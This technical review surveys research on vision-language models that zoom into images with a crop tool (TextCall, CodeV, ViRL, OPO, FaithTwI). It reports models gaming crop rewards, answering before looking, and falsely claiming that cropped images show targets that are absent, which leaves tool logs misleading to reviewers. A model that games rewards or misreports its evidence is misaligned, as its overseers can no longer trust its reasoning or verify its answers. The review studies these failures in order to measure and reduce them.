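| Untrained, with tools | 62.8 | 54.8 | 50.0 | 60.8 |
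| Untrained, answering directly | 80.6 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 73.9 |

At both sizes, the model that never saw a crop had the higher average, by 4.2 points with 9,500 examples and 1.4 with 65,000. On V\*, the larger models differed by one question. TextCall was also faster, taking 2.9 seconds per V\* question instead of 4.1, mainly because it didn't have to process extra images.

The last row makes these results less impressive, because the untrained model has a higher average than any of the trained ones when it answers directly from the photograph. Using tools lowered its score by 13 points, and training recovered part of that loss. The comparison shows that a model can recover part of the loss without seeing crops, but not that writing crop calls made it better at looking at pictures.

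### A reinforcement-learning run with no calls left

Shao and colleagues then trained both of the larger models further with GRPO. Correctness made up 80% of the reward and format the other 20%, with no bonus for tool use. The ordinary model, which received its crops, had stopped calling tools by step 300 and still made no calls at step 800. TextCall also stopped, around step 200, but it later resumed and was calling its tool on 75% of questions at step 800.

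The first result is the collapse in zooming already seen in Pixel Reasoner and DeepEyes without their bonuses. At step 800, the model scored 75.4% on V\* and 76.6% on HR-Bench 4K without zooming.

TextCall's behaviour is harder to explain because its calls return no information, so there is even less reason to make them. Shao and colleagues suggest that it kept calling because that was the procedure it had learned, but the ordinary model had learned to call too. There was only one run of each kind, and TextCall's call rate had already fallen from 83% at step 700, so a longer run might have ended differently. The calls didn't clearly make TextCall more accurate. It scored 81.7% on V\* and 73.9% on HR-Bench 4K, better than the ordinary model on one and worse on the other.

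The TextCall runs show that a crop request proves little by itself. In one published example, the model asks for a crop around a motorcyclist, receives the placeholder instead, and writes that the helmet appears white. The answer is right, and the text is much like that of the ordinary model, which did receive the crop. Someone reading only the text could easily assume that the model had seen a close-up.

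### Which parts of the call matter

Shao and colleagues argue that the benefit usually credited to the crop comes from the text the model writes before it, which states where to look and what to look for. To test this, they trained four versions of the model on the same 9,500 questions, with different parts of the text removed. All four received placeholders instead of crops.

| Text kept in training | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | CV-Bench 2D | Mean |
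|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and crop code | 77.0 | 71.5 | 70.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning only | 67.0 | 72.1 | 59.8 | 66.3 |
| Crop code only | 64.9 | 65.5 | 55.1 | 61.8 |
| Neither | 79.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 71.6 |

Shao and colleagues focus on the first three rows and conclude that the reasoning and the code both contribute. The fourth row, which appears only in an appendix, is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. With both parts removed, the model is left with an empty tool call, yet it almost matches the full version and beats it on two of the three benchmarks. They explain that this model learned nothing from the missing text and fell back on its original ability to answer directly. That is probably right. But then the middle rows may score low because half a call is harmful, in which case their scores don't show that a whole call helps.

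The coordinates don't seem to matter much either. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 3,300 examples with correct coordinates, and again with coordinates shuffled between examples, so that the boxes pointed at arbitrary places. Over three runs of each, average accuracy was 78.3% with correct coordinates and 78.6% with shuffled ones. These models answered directly in the tests, without calling a tool, so the experiment is weak evidence about how coordinates affect an actual zoom. It does show that training on misplaced boxes need not lower accuracy, so they can't be detected from accuracy alone.

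In a final test, a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the text and answered 1,000 training questions. It got 51.2% right from the question alone, 73.5% with the original picture, and 73.1% with the first passage of reasoning and the crop code instead of the picture. The text helped about as much as the picture, but the model that wrote it had seen the picture and could have included the answer, as DeepEyes did when it wrote "green" before zooming. Shao and colleagues found the answer in the code in fewer than 1% of cases, but they don't report checking the reasoning for it. The test also didn't use any returned crops, so it can't show what a crop would add.

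### What the results leave open

TextCall's main comparison uses one base model, one set of training examples and one run at each size. TextCall acknowledges these limits. The choice of questions is a larger limit. The untrained model already answers 81% of V\* correctly from the whole photograph, so a crop could make a difference on few of the questions.

Returned images may matter more in systems like Mini-o3, whose low limit on image size leaves some details visible only in a crop. Wang and colleagues found large effects when they replaced Mini-o3's crops. Shao and colleagues didn't train a system of that kind. The released DeepEyesV2, which receives its images and had a larger cold start, also scored slightly higher than TextCall after reinforcement learning on V\* and both versions of HR-Bench. The gaps are at most 2.1 points, and the difference in training could account for them.

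Shao and colleagues suggest harder tasks where an image might be essential, such as folding or rotating an object, or comparing slight differences between two technical drawings, because the results are difficult to describe before seeing them. They tried one task of a different type, in which an image generator fills the gaps in a picture with candidate pieces. Average accuracy was about 41% both with and without the returned images, but the test had only 50 questions. A simpler test would be to read a licence plate in an 8K photograph when the digits are unreadable at the resolution the model receives, since no description of where to look can replace the crop.

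### A better model with a less informative crop

A gain in tool-free accuracy helps someone who only wants correct answers. In the worked example, the user gets 84 right answers out of 100 instead of 74. The model could also give 80 of them without zooming, which is faster and uses less compute. On V\*, DeepEyesV2 writes an average of 354 tokens per question with tools and 56 without, and the number of correct answers differs by three. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) describes this tool-free improvement as incidental and unstable in ordinary tool training, and tries to produce it on purpose.

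The same gain makes the crop less informative to someone checking the answers. Before training, 8 of the 74 right answers (11%) depended on access to the tool. After training, 5 of 84 (6%) did. If the model still zooms on every question, it looks just as careful in the logs as before, but an even larger share of the crops accompany answers it would have given without the tool, and the logs don't show which ones.

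A crop the model didn't need can still help a person check its answer. In the 37 failures where Qwen2.5-VL cropped the right area but answered wrongly, a reader could have caught the mistake by looking at the crop. In the 52 where it cropped the wrong area, a reader could have seen that the target was missing and distrusted the answer. In the 271 failures without a zoom, there was no crop to check.

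## CodeV: rewarding crops that contain the evidence

A crop helps someone check an answer only if it shows what the question is about. When the model can answer from the whole image, an outcome reward does little to ensure this. Several groups have therefore started to reward the crop itself, which requires measuring whether it is relevant.

### Right answers from the wrong region

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced ViEBench, a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions about high-resolution pictures of shops, streets, industrial sites and daily life. Half the questions test perception, and the other half also require prior knowledge and several steps of reasoning. Annotators drew a box around the smallest area needed to answer each question. On average, the box fills 0.32% of the picture for perception questions and 0.63% for reasoning questions.

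For a crop $C$ and an annotated box $T$, the score is:

$$\text{IoA} = \max\left(\frac{\text{area}(C \cap T)}{\text{area}(T)},\ \frac{\text{area}(C \cap T)}{\text{area}(C)}\right)$$

A crop that scores above 0.5 counts as showing the right region. The 200-by-200 crop around the cart scores 1 because it covers the whole cart. The entire photograph would also score 1, and so would a ten-pixel square of green paint from the middle of the cart. The measure is lenient, so a crop that fails it has usually missed by a lot.

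ViEBench then sorts rollouts by region and answer (in percent):

| Model | Questions | Right region, right answer | Right region, wrong answer | Wrong region, right answer | Wrong region, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Perception | 41 | 3 | 38 | 18 |
| DeepEyes | Reasoning | 27 | 13 | 33 | 27 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Perception | 54 | 12 | 24 | 11 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Reasoning | 40 | 23 | 23 | 15 |
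| Mini-o3 | Perception | 65 | 10 | 8 | 17 |
| Mini-o3 | Reasoning | 47 | 28 | 11 | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Perception | 71 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Reasoning | 56 | 13 | 17 | 15 |

DeepEyes looked at the wrong region in 38 of its 79 correct perception answers (48%) and 33 of its 60 correct reasoning answers (55%). For Mini-o3, the shares were about 11% and 19%. Thyme has the highest published figure, with 57% of its reasoning rollouts reaching the right answer after looking at the wrong region. But it zoomed on only 7% of the reasoning questions, and its percentages fit a total of seven rollouts, so the 57% is probably four of seven.

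Li and colleagues chose tiny targets to force models to zoom, but this only partly worked. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting model for DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Mini-o3, answered 74% of the perception questions and 58% of the reasoning questions without any tool.

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found much the same on V\* without using boxes. They gave GPT-4o the question and each crop, and asked whether the crop clearly showed any object mentioned in the question. A rollout passed if at least one of its crops did. Among rollouts with correct answers, 57% of DeepEyes's and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's passed. This test is lenient on questions about relative position, because a crop showing only one of the two objects passes even though it isn't enough to answer the question.

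### How CodeV scores a crop

CodeV starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and, like Thyme, edits pictures by writing Python. Its cold start uses 333,000 of Thyme's training examples. When Hou and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without the cold start, the model exploited the tool reward if it was easy to earn, and stopped writing code once they added penalties.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts each question eight times. The main reward for a rollout with $n$ blocks of code is:

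$$R = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\, r_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ scores the answer and has the larger weight, while $r_t$ scores what each block of code returned. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the question and the returned image. Under its published prompt, the score is 1 if the image clearly contains at least one object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match.

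The judge does not receive the model's reasoning or code. Hou and colleagues tried judging these in early experiments and found it brittle and expensive. It is easier to tell whether a crop contains a cart than whether a paragraph of reasoning is sound, and withholding the reasoning means that a persuasive paragraph can't affect the score. Hou and colleagues also considered scoring overlap with annotated boxes, but this would need a box for every question and wouldn't work for tasks without a target region.

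Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.5 and the model attempts the cart question four times. CodeV's advantage is the reward minus the group average, without the division by the standard deviation:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Crops the cart, answers "green" | 1.5 | +0.47 |
| Crops bare pavement, answers "green" | 1.125 | +0.09 |
| Answers "green" directly | 1.0 | −0.03 |
| Crops the cart, answers "red" | 0.5 | −0.53 |

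Unlike the DeepEyes reward, this one clearly favours the good crop over the useless one. But a crop of bare pavement still scores 0.25, which on this scale is more than no crop earns, so the prompt in effect contains a small bonus for using the tool. Averaging also lowers the score for searching, since a miss followed by a hit scores 0.625, while a hit on the first try scores 1.

For questions that don't require a visual search, Hou and colleagues keep the tool reward near zero and apply only penalties. They penalize invalid coordinates, repeated crops that change nothing, avoidable code errors, and reading and saving images as a kind of scratchpad.

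The reward has no separate penalty for crop size. Hou and colleagues rely on the cold start, whose examples mostly contain tight crops, and on the judge to give a low score when the target is small or barely visible. But the published prompt doesn't mention size. In one of their examples of unfaithful behaviour, CodeV is asked where a person is standing relative to a recycling bin. Its first crop misses the bin, so it takes another that covers 73% of the picture and answers from that. A judge that followed the prompt could easily give this crop full marks. Liu and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this problem when they rewarded sufficient crops without a size term.

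### What CodeV gained

The table shows accuracy in percent and the share of all questions on which the model both answered correctly and made a relevant crop, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | V\*: correct | V\*: correct and relevant | HR-Bench 4K: correct | HR-Bench 4K: correct and relevant | HR-Bench 8K: correct | HR-Bench 8K: correct and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 73.1 | 24.7 | 69.1 | 6.7 |
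| Pixel Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 70.1 | 20.1 | 68.5 | 7.6 |
| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 76.8 | 1.0 | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 76.1 | 33.5 | 71.3 | 13.3 |

On V\*, CodeV and DeepEyes are equally accurate, but CodeV produces a relevant crop on 18 more questions per hundred. The result is much weaker on HR-Bench 8K, where zooming can help most. Fewer than one in five of CodeV's correct answers there came with a crop of the target.

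In this test, GPT-4o is given almost the same question as the judge was given in training, so CodeV's training rewarded something very close to what the test measures. Using a different judge reduces the risk that the model only learned the training judge's quirks. Human labels would have been a stronger check.

Hou and colleagues also varied the training. The first two columns of scores are averages over all their reasoning and perception benchmarks.

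| Version | Reasoning | Perception | V\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.7 | 62.8 | 75.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no cold start | 52.9 | 67.0 | 78.5 |
| Cold start only | 47.7 | 61.7 | 76.4 |
| Cold start, accuracy reward only | 51.2 | 67.5 | 82.7 |
| Cold start, crop reward, GPT-5-nano as judge | 52.4 | 68.7 | 84.3 |
| Cold start, crop reward, Qwen as judge (CodeV) | 54.2 | 69.7 | 84.8 |

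Adding the crop reward to the accuracy reward raised the V\* score by 2.1 points, or four questions. It had a bigger effect on behaviour, since the version trained with only the accuracy reward drifted towards text-only reasoning. The choice of judge affected the average scores about as much as using a judge at all. These comparisons measure accuracy but not the relevance of the crops, so they don't show how much of the improvement in CodeV's crops came from the cold start.

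Hou and colleagues also replaced the images returned by the tools on V\*. With random crops, CodeV's reasoning changed in 83% of rollouts and its later tool calls in 45%, compared with 5% and 0.5% for DeepEyes. They conclude that CodeV relies on its tool outputs. This seems right for its reasoning and tool calls, but the evidence is weaker for its answers, which changed in 8.9% of cases (about 17 questions), compared with 5.2% (about 10) for DeepEyes. CodeV often detected a problem, switched to reasoning in text and gave the same answer as before.

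### Overlap with a labelled box

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Intention*, reward overlap with a known region instead of using a judge during training. Their method, Visual Rationale Learning (ViRL), therefore needs a labelled box for each question. They started with about 200,000 examples from existing datasets. One model writes questions about parts of a picture, a detector finds the relevant object, and another model checks the answer and the box. They then removed questions with large target regions and gave less weight to those that didn't need a close look, which left about 8,000 examples. Since the pipeline is largely automatic, if the detector makes an error and the check misses it, the wrong region is treated as correct in training.

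If a crop's intersection over union with the labelled box is $u$, it earns:

$$r(u) = r_0\,\text{sign}(u - h) + \eta \left\lfloor \frac{\max(0,\, u - h)}{\Delta} \right\rfloor$$

A crop whose overlap is above the threshold $h$ earns $r_0$, plus $\eta$ for each further step of size $\Delta$. A crop below the threshold loses $r_0$, and a rollout without a crop gets 0. ViRL averages these scores over the rollout's crops, subtracts a penalty if there are too many crops, and adds the result to the rewards for accuracy and format.

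The threshold is hard to set. At 0.5, the model's early crops nearly all failed, and it learned to avoid the penalty by not zooming. At 0.2, poor crops passed. Wang and colleagues settled on a rule that starts lenient and becomes stricter.

With a tight label, the 200-by-200 crop around the cart would have an overlap of only 0.09, so it would get the same penalty as a crop of bare pavement. Padding the label to 100 by 100 pixels, as ViRL pads some of its labels, would raise the overlap to 0.25, which passes the lower threshold but not the higher one. ViEBench's results suggest that this strictness is a mistake. The Qwen3-VL models took fairly large crops and answered well, while DeepEyes's tighter crops brought no such benefit. Li and colleagues also warn against optimising too hard for tight boxes.

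ViRL also adjusts the advantage of a crop's tokens according to the crop's quality. In a successful rollout, it increases the advantage for good crops and reduces it for bad ones. In a failed rollout, it penalizes bad crops more and good crops less. A bad crop can still be reinforced if the model reaches the correct answer by luck, but more weakly than under standard GRPO.

| Version | V\* accuracy (%) | Zooms that hit the evidence (%) | Zooms per question |
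|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.4 | 28.2 | 2.65 |
| No overlap reward | 87.6 | – | – |
| Unfiltered training data | 79.9 | 47.3 | 1.39 |
| No separate credit for crops | 88.9 | 78.2 | 1.17 |
| Full ViRL | 90.4 | 87.3 | 1.04 |

Without the overlap reward, the model stopped zooming but lost only 2.8 points of accuracy. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model just for zooming, it zoomed more often, but its crops got no better and its accuracy often fell.

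### Scoring a crop by its effect on the next passage

The contrastive reward from Helm and Gurevych requires neither boxes nor a judge. If a rollout ends in a correct answer, a program takes a different crop from the same picture and calculates how probable the model's second passage would have been after that crop. It doesn't generate a new passage, which keeps the cost low. For each token, with probability $p_i$ after the real crop and $p'_i$ after the other one, the score is:

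$$r_i = \log \frac{2p_i}{p_i + p'_i}$$

Suppose the word "green" has a probability of 0.9 after the crop of the cart and 0.3 after a crop of bare pavement. Its score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the crop made no difference, the score would be 0. The program limits how negative a single token's score can be, adds up the scores and maps the total to a value between −1 and 1. The result counts for a tenth as much as a correct answer. For the first 30% of training, the alternative crop doesn't overlap with the real one, and after that it moves gradually closer, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

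This reward comes closest of those in this section to testing causal use, since it depends on whether the crop changes what the model is likely to write. But it doesn't test whether the crop is relevant to the question. A model could crop a lamp post, describe it in detail and then answer "green" from the whole photograph. The rollout would still earn the bonus, because the description would fit the real crop much better than the alternative.

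The model also writes the passage that determines its own score, and Helm and Gurevych found several ways it can exploit this. When the alternative crops never overlapped with the real one, the model raised its reward by adjusting the length of the second passage and reusing words from the first. InternVL and Gemma, two other model families, told the crops apart by the coordinates in the tool call instead of by the images. The fix was to keep those coordinates unchanged and swap only the image.

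The gain in accuracy was small. The contrastive version averaged 75.4% over four benchmarks, 0.6 points more than the version trained with a DeepEyes-style bonus. After further training on VisualProbe with an accuracy reward alone, the contrastive version scored 77.1% and the other 75.9%. The contrastive version also beat Mini-o3, which scored 75.9%, while zooming only once per question.

Helm and Gurevych also built a synthetic test to measure the crops directly. Each picture is a grid of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance, and the model has to identify the one in a given cell. Before the further training, the plain bonus did slightly better, with crops that covered 90% of the target cell on average, compared with 87% for the contrastive reward. Across eight models, accuracy correlated more strongly with coverage of the target (0.93) than with intersection over union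 (0.53), which is another reason to doubt rewards for tight boxes.

### Credit for the coordinates alone

*Learning Where to Look* (2026) begins by analyzing errors on V\*. Qwen3-VL-8B got 23 questions wrong, and in about 17 of them its crops lacked the evidence. After DeepEyes-style training, it got 19 wrong, and in about 15 of them its crops lacked the evidence. The model is also less certain when it writes coordinates than when it writes ordinary text, so it may crop a different region if it attempts the same zoom again.

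The paper's method, Observation Policy Optimization (OPO), uses this uncertainty. For each question, the model first produces two ordinary rollouts. OPO then returns to the point just before an uncertain zoom and has the model continue from there several more times, for up to eight rollouts in total. It discards new crops that overlap too much with earlier ones. The remaining rollouts share the same text up to the zoom, so comparing them mostly shows the effect of where the model zoomed.

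A judge model receives the question, the correct answer and the crop. It scores the crop 1 if the evidence is sufficient, 0 if it is partial and −1 if it is insufficient. Suppose three alternative crops show the whole cart, half of it and bare pavement. Their advantages, calculated within this group, are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. OPO applies these advantages only to the tokens that specify the crop, and the rest of the rollout gets the usual advantage for its outcome.

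If the model crops the cart and then answers "red", OPO can reinforce the coordinates while discouraging the answer. CodeV applies one advantage to the whole rollout, so the good coordinates in the earlier example would also get −0.53.

OPO uses the same training questions as DeepEyes and needs no boxes. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it scored 92.7% on V\*, 85.5% on HR-Bench 4K and 80.8% on HR-Bench 8K, compared with 90.1%, 82.4% and 77.8% for DeepEyes-style training in the same set-up. The 2-billion-parameter version gained more, with a 6.9-point improvement on HR-Bench 4K. Spreading the crop's score over the whole rollout lowered the smaller model's V\* accuracy from 85.9% to 83.8%, so the targeted credit seems to help.

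Giving the judge the correct answer makes its task easier, but may also make it more likely to accept crops that lack the evidence. For example, a judge given the answer "green" might accept a crop of a green awning that doesn't contain the cart.

The four methods compare as follows on V\*. The baseline for CodeV and ViRL has no reward for crops, and the baseline for the other two has a DeepEyes-style bonus.

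| Method | What it scores | What it needs besides answers | Baseline (%) | With the method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | Whether the crop shows an object from the question | A judge model | 82.7 | 84.8 |
| ViRL | Overlap with the target | A labelled box per question | 87.6 | 90.4 |
| Contrastive reward | Effect on the next passage | Nothing | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| OPO (8B) | Whether the crop contains enough evidence | A judge model | 90.1 | 92.7 |

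Each gain is two to five more questions answered correctly, so the stronger argument for these rewards is that they give a reviewer crops worth inspecting.

### Relevant crops that the model misreads

In one ViEBench example, Pixel Reasoner has to describe a child's posture. It crops the child almost perfectly, then writes that the standing child is sitting. CodeV's judge would give this crop the full score, ViRL would reward the overlap, and OPO would reinforce the coordinates. Only the answer reward would penalize the misreading, and only if the final answer were wrong. Zhao and colleagues later found that CodeV can also fail to acknowledge a target that its crop plainly shows.

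These three methods also give full credit for a good crop that comes too late to affect the answer, as when a model writes "green" before it crops the cart.

Rewarding relevant crops changes what a reviewer can learn from the log. When DeepEyes crops bare pavement and answers "green", the crop is a sign that the answer came from somewhere else. Training a model to produce relevant crops makes this sign rarer, even if the model's answer is still fixed before it crops.

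## FaithTwI: training on questions that need the zoom

The judge in CodeV's reward scores each crop but not what the model then writes about it. Zhao and colleagues tested whether that text matches the crop. CodeV usually reported no target even when the crop showed it, while DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner often reported targets that weren't there. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the training questions were the cause, because the model could answer many of them without zooming. They trained a new model, FaithTwI, on questions chosen to require zooming (TwI stands for "thinking with images"). It describes its crops far more accurately, but their evidence that the choice of questions caused the improvement is weak.

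### Swapping the first crop

The test uses V\*, whose annotations mark the location of each target. For the cart question, it would go like this:

1. The model writes its first passage and requests a zoom.
2. Instead of the requested crop, the program returns either a crop centred on the cart or a random part of the photograph without it.
3. The model writes its next passage.
4. A judge model decides whether that passage claims that the cart is visible.

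The researchers ran V\* three times and also tried plain grey and black images. Recognition accuracy is the share of target and random crops for which the model correctly indicates whether the target is present. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Denies a visible target | Claims an absent target, random crop | Claims an absent target, black image | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
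| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 50.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 95.1 | 70.8 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 55.2 |
| FaithTwI | 8.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 94.5 |

Either error rate is misleading on its own. A program that always printed "I can see it" would never miss a visible target, but it would report every absent one as visible. A program that always printed "I can't see it" would make the opposite error. Both would get 50% recognition accuracy without using the image. DeepEyes behaves much like the first program and CodeV much like the second, so a check for invented objects alone would rank CodeV the best of the four.

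The swap doesn't seem to cause the errors. When the models received their own crops, DeepEyes still reported the target as present in 94.1% of the crops that missed it, and CodeV reported it as absent in 84.1% of the crops that showed it. Pixel Reasoner did worse on its own misses than on random crops, wrongly reporting the target in 91.9% of them, perhaps because those misses tend to show something that resembles the target.

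The original photograph is still in the context, so a model that receives a crop of bare pavement and writes "the cart is green" may be correctly describing the photograph. Human annotators labelled what each model did after a crop that missed the target. DeepEyes carried on as if the target were in the crop in 90.9% of cases. The other 9.1% went into a mixed category that includes answering from the original photograph, so reading from the photograph probably explains only a small part of the result.

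CodeV's retries are poor evidence that it checked its crops. It zoomed again after 76.2% of the crops that missed the target, but it also usually labels the target as absent when the crop does show it.

The human labels also support the automatic judge. Four annotators labelled 672 responses without knowing which model had written each one or what kind of image the model had received. On the swapped images, they agreed with the judge 95.6% of the time. By their labels, FaithTwI's recognition accuracy was 90.5% on this smaller sample, still far above that of the other three models. The judge was much less reliable at deciding whether a model's own crop showed the target, so the swapped crops are the better test.

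### False claims rise as DeepEyes trains

To find out where the false claims come from, Zhao and colleagues repeated the training of DeepEyes with its released code and tested the model every ten steps. These are the percentages at the start and end:

| | Before training | After 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy on V\* | 71.9 | 83.3 |
| Tool-free accuracy on HR-Bench 4K | 69.3 | 73.5 |
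| Denies a visible target | 24.6 | 0 |
| Claims an absent target | 51.7 | 100 |

With equal numbers of both kinds of crop, the error rates imply a recognition accuracy of about 62% before training and 50% after. The model could tell the crops apart slightly before training, but afterward its text no longer reflected any difference. This decline didn't show in the benchmark score. The trained model scored 85.5% on V\* with its tool, only 2.2 points higher than without it.

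Zhao and colleagues blame the questions that the model can answer from the whole picture, because it can misread the crop and still be right. This explains why the text could stop matching the crop, but not why the model came to claim that it saw the target. One possibility is that when the model claims to see the target, it answers immediately and is often right, whereas when it admits a miss, it zooms again and risks another error. GRPO would then reinforce the false claim along with the right answer. The experiment doesn't test this, and it is a single run in which DeepEyes also earned a bonus for zooming.

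DeepEyes often reaches its final answer even earlier. For 88.0% of V\* questions, the judge found an answer in the first passage, before any crop, and 95.2% of those answers matched the final one. DeepEyes had therefore reached its final answer before the first crop on 83.7% of the questions.

This may help explain DeepEyes' false claims, but it doesn't explain those of Pixel Reasoner and CodeV, which often misreport their crops even though they gave early answers on only 21.8% and 8.2% of questions. FaithTwI gave early answers on 20.4%, about as often as Pixel Reasoner.

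Attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token as it writes, doesn't reliably show whether the model relies on a crop either. While writing the passage after the first crop, DeepEyes gives the crop 0.7% of its attention, CodeV 1.1% and FaithTwI 7.7%. Zhao and colleagues take FaithTwI's higher share as a sign that it relies more on the crop, but Pixel Reasoner gives the crop 6.0% and still makes many false claims.

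The 83.7% figure also depends on how often DeepEyes zooms, and two audits got different results on that. Zhao and colleagues recorded a tool call on every V\* question, while Wang and colleagues found no tool call on 19.4% of V\* questions and 9.5% of HR-Bench 4K questions. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, at most 80.6% of V\* questions could have an answer settled before a crop, because the rest had no crop. Both groups used the released model and its official settings, and it is unclear why their results differ.

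The study gives inconsistent tool-call rates for Pixel Reasoner. Zhao and colleagues write that all three older models call tools on over 94% of questions, but their detailed results put Pixel Reasoner at 75.9% on V\*, 51.8% on HR-Bench 4K and 41.4% on HR-Bench 8K. The swap test covers only rollouts that include a zoom, so it leaves out about a quarter of Pixel Reasoner's attempts at V\* questions.

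### Writing questions about small objects

To get questions that need a zoom, Zhao and colleagues built an automatic pipeline:

1. A program divides each large photograph into overlapping tiles. A model called Qwen3.8-27B lists the types of object in each tile, and SAM3, a model that finds objects matching a description, locates them.
2. The program keeps objects that fit in a box of 64 by 64 pixels. The 60-pixel cart would just qualify.
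3. The Qwen model looks at an object up close and writes a question about a detail, such as its colour or the text on it, or about its position relative to another small object.
4. The Qwen model then checks the question. It has to pick out the intended object from a set of numbered boxes, which tests whether the description is clear. It answers several times from close-up views to settle the reference answer, and tries to guess the answer without the picture. If it can guess correctly, the pipeline rejects the question.

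One question that passed asks for the colour of the lower part of a waste bin next to a bald man in a white shirt at an outdoor market. The same model writes and checks the questions, so some of its mistakes could pass unnoticed.

The pipeline produced about 13,000 questions, of which 7.5% are deliberately unanswerable. For these, a program blurs the evidence, fills it with grey or covers it with a patch from elsewhere in the picture, and the correct response is that the answer cannot be determined. A model could learn to respond this way whenever it noticed an edit, so the training data also includes pictures edited in the same ways outside the evidence, where the original answer is still correct.

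This precaution doesn't remove every clue. One unanswerable question is about the shirt of a person in a courtyard, but the patch covers the whole person and leaves visible seams. The model might detect that the person is missing without learning anything about unreadable details.

### Choosing questions for the current model

A small target doesn't guarantee that the model needs a crop, and a question that needs one early in training may not need one later. Zhao and colleagues therefore test candidate questions on the current model throughout reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times from the whole picture $I$, then several times from the picture together with the correct crop $V^+$. It can't call the tool in either case. A question $q$ passes if the crop raises accuracy by at least a threshold $\delta$:

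$$\text{acc}(I, V^+, q) - \text{acc}(I, q) \geq \delta$$

As an illustration, suppose the model answers eight times under each condition and the threshold is 0.25. The study doesn't specify either number.

| Question | Correct from picture | Correct with crop | Gain | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, early in training | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Cart, later in training | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.125 | No |
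| Illegible licence plate | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | No |

FaithTwI stops training on the cart question once the model can answer it from the whole photograph. It never trains on the licence plate question, because even the right crop hardly helps the model answer it.

Giving the model the correct crop shows how much the evidence helps, regardless of whether the model could have found it. During training rollouts, the model gets only the photograph and has to choose its own crops.

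DeepEyes also filtered its questions by how much the tool helped, but only once, before training, so the filter couldn't drop the cart question once the model no longer needed the crop. *$R^2$*, a paper from the same month, also filters training examples by how useful the tool is.

FaithTwI selected a question in 10,901 of 48,299 checks during training (22.6%). Even though the questions were written about tiny objects, the correct crop usually helped the current model too little for a question to be selected. The selection rate stayed between 17.9% and 27.9% throughout, so useful questions didn't run out as the model improved.

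### A bonus for answering directly

The selection rule depends on accurately measuring what the model can answer without the tool. If the model almost always zooms, it gets little practice at answering directly, and its accuracy without the tool may understate what it can see. The rule would then select questions that don't need a crop.

Zhao and colleagues therefore add a bonus for correct answers reached without a zoom. The bonus applies only if at least six of the 12 rollouts in a group are correct, including at least three without a zoom. Before the format reward is added, a correct answer earns 0.9, or 1.1 with the bonus.

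Suppose five rollouts answer the cart question correctly without zooming, four answer it correctly after zooming, and three get it wrong. The advantages are +0.77 for each correct answer without a zoom, +0.32 for each correct answer with a zoom, and −1.70 for each wrong answer.

On easy questions, this bonus can discourage zooming, just as the DeepEyes bonus can discourage direct answers. When Zhao and colleagues kept the bonus but stopped selecting questions, tool use fell below 1% by step 24. With both the bonus and the selection, the model still used the zoom in 88.8% of rollouts at the end of training. Selection seems to prevent the drop by supplying questions on which direct answers are often wrong.

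### Accuracy with and without the tool

FaithTwI starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trains for 40 steps after its cold start. Its accuracy reached 90.1% on V\*, up from 78.5% for the starting model, and 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K, up from 67.9%.

Much of FaithTwI's improvement on HR-Bench 8K depends on the zoom tool. At first, access to the tool lowered the model's accuracy from 68.8% to 62.4%. By the end of training, the model scored 71.5% without the tool and 77.3% with it. A separate version trained and tested without the tool scored 70.6%, which also suggests that zooming contributes. In the DeepEyes replication, the tool added only one point on the same benchmark.

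FaithTwI's crops are also more relevant. Human annotators found the target in 90.9% of its first crops on V\*, compared with 67.5% for CodeV and 66.3% for DeepEyes. Unlike the reward Hou and colleagues designed for CodeV, FaithTwI's doesn't score the crops, but its cold start includes examples of correct ones.

The method also worked with two newer 4-billion-parameter models. The version based on Qwen3.5-4B scored 95.1% on V\* and 84.5% on HR-Bench 8K. Zhao and colleagues report only accuracy for these versions, so we don't know whether they are as faithful to what their crops show.

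### What made the reading truthful?

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and got these results, in percent. Dashes mark versions without recognition results. Those versions all trained with almost no zooming or with no tool at all.

| Version | V\* accuracy | HR-Bench 8K accuracy | Denies a visible target | Claims an absent target | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
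| Full method | 90.1 | 77.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 |
| No selection | 86.4 | 71.5 | – | – | – |
| No direct-answer bonus | 90.1 | 74.8 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 92.6 |
| Neither selection nor bonus | 90.1 | 71.9 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 91.9 |
| DeepEyes questions | 85.5 | 69.0 | – | – | – |
| No tool in reinforcement learning | 86.9 | 70.6 | – | – | – |
| No unanswerable questions | 89.4 | 74.6 | 13.3 | 3.7 | 91.5 |
| No cold start | 88.0 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 51.9 |

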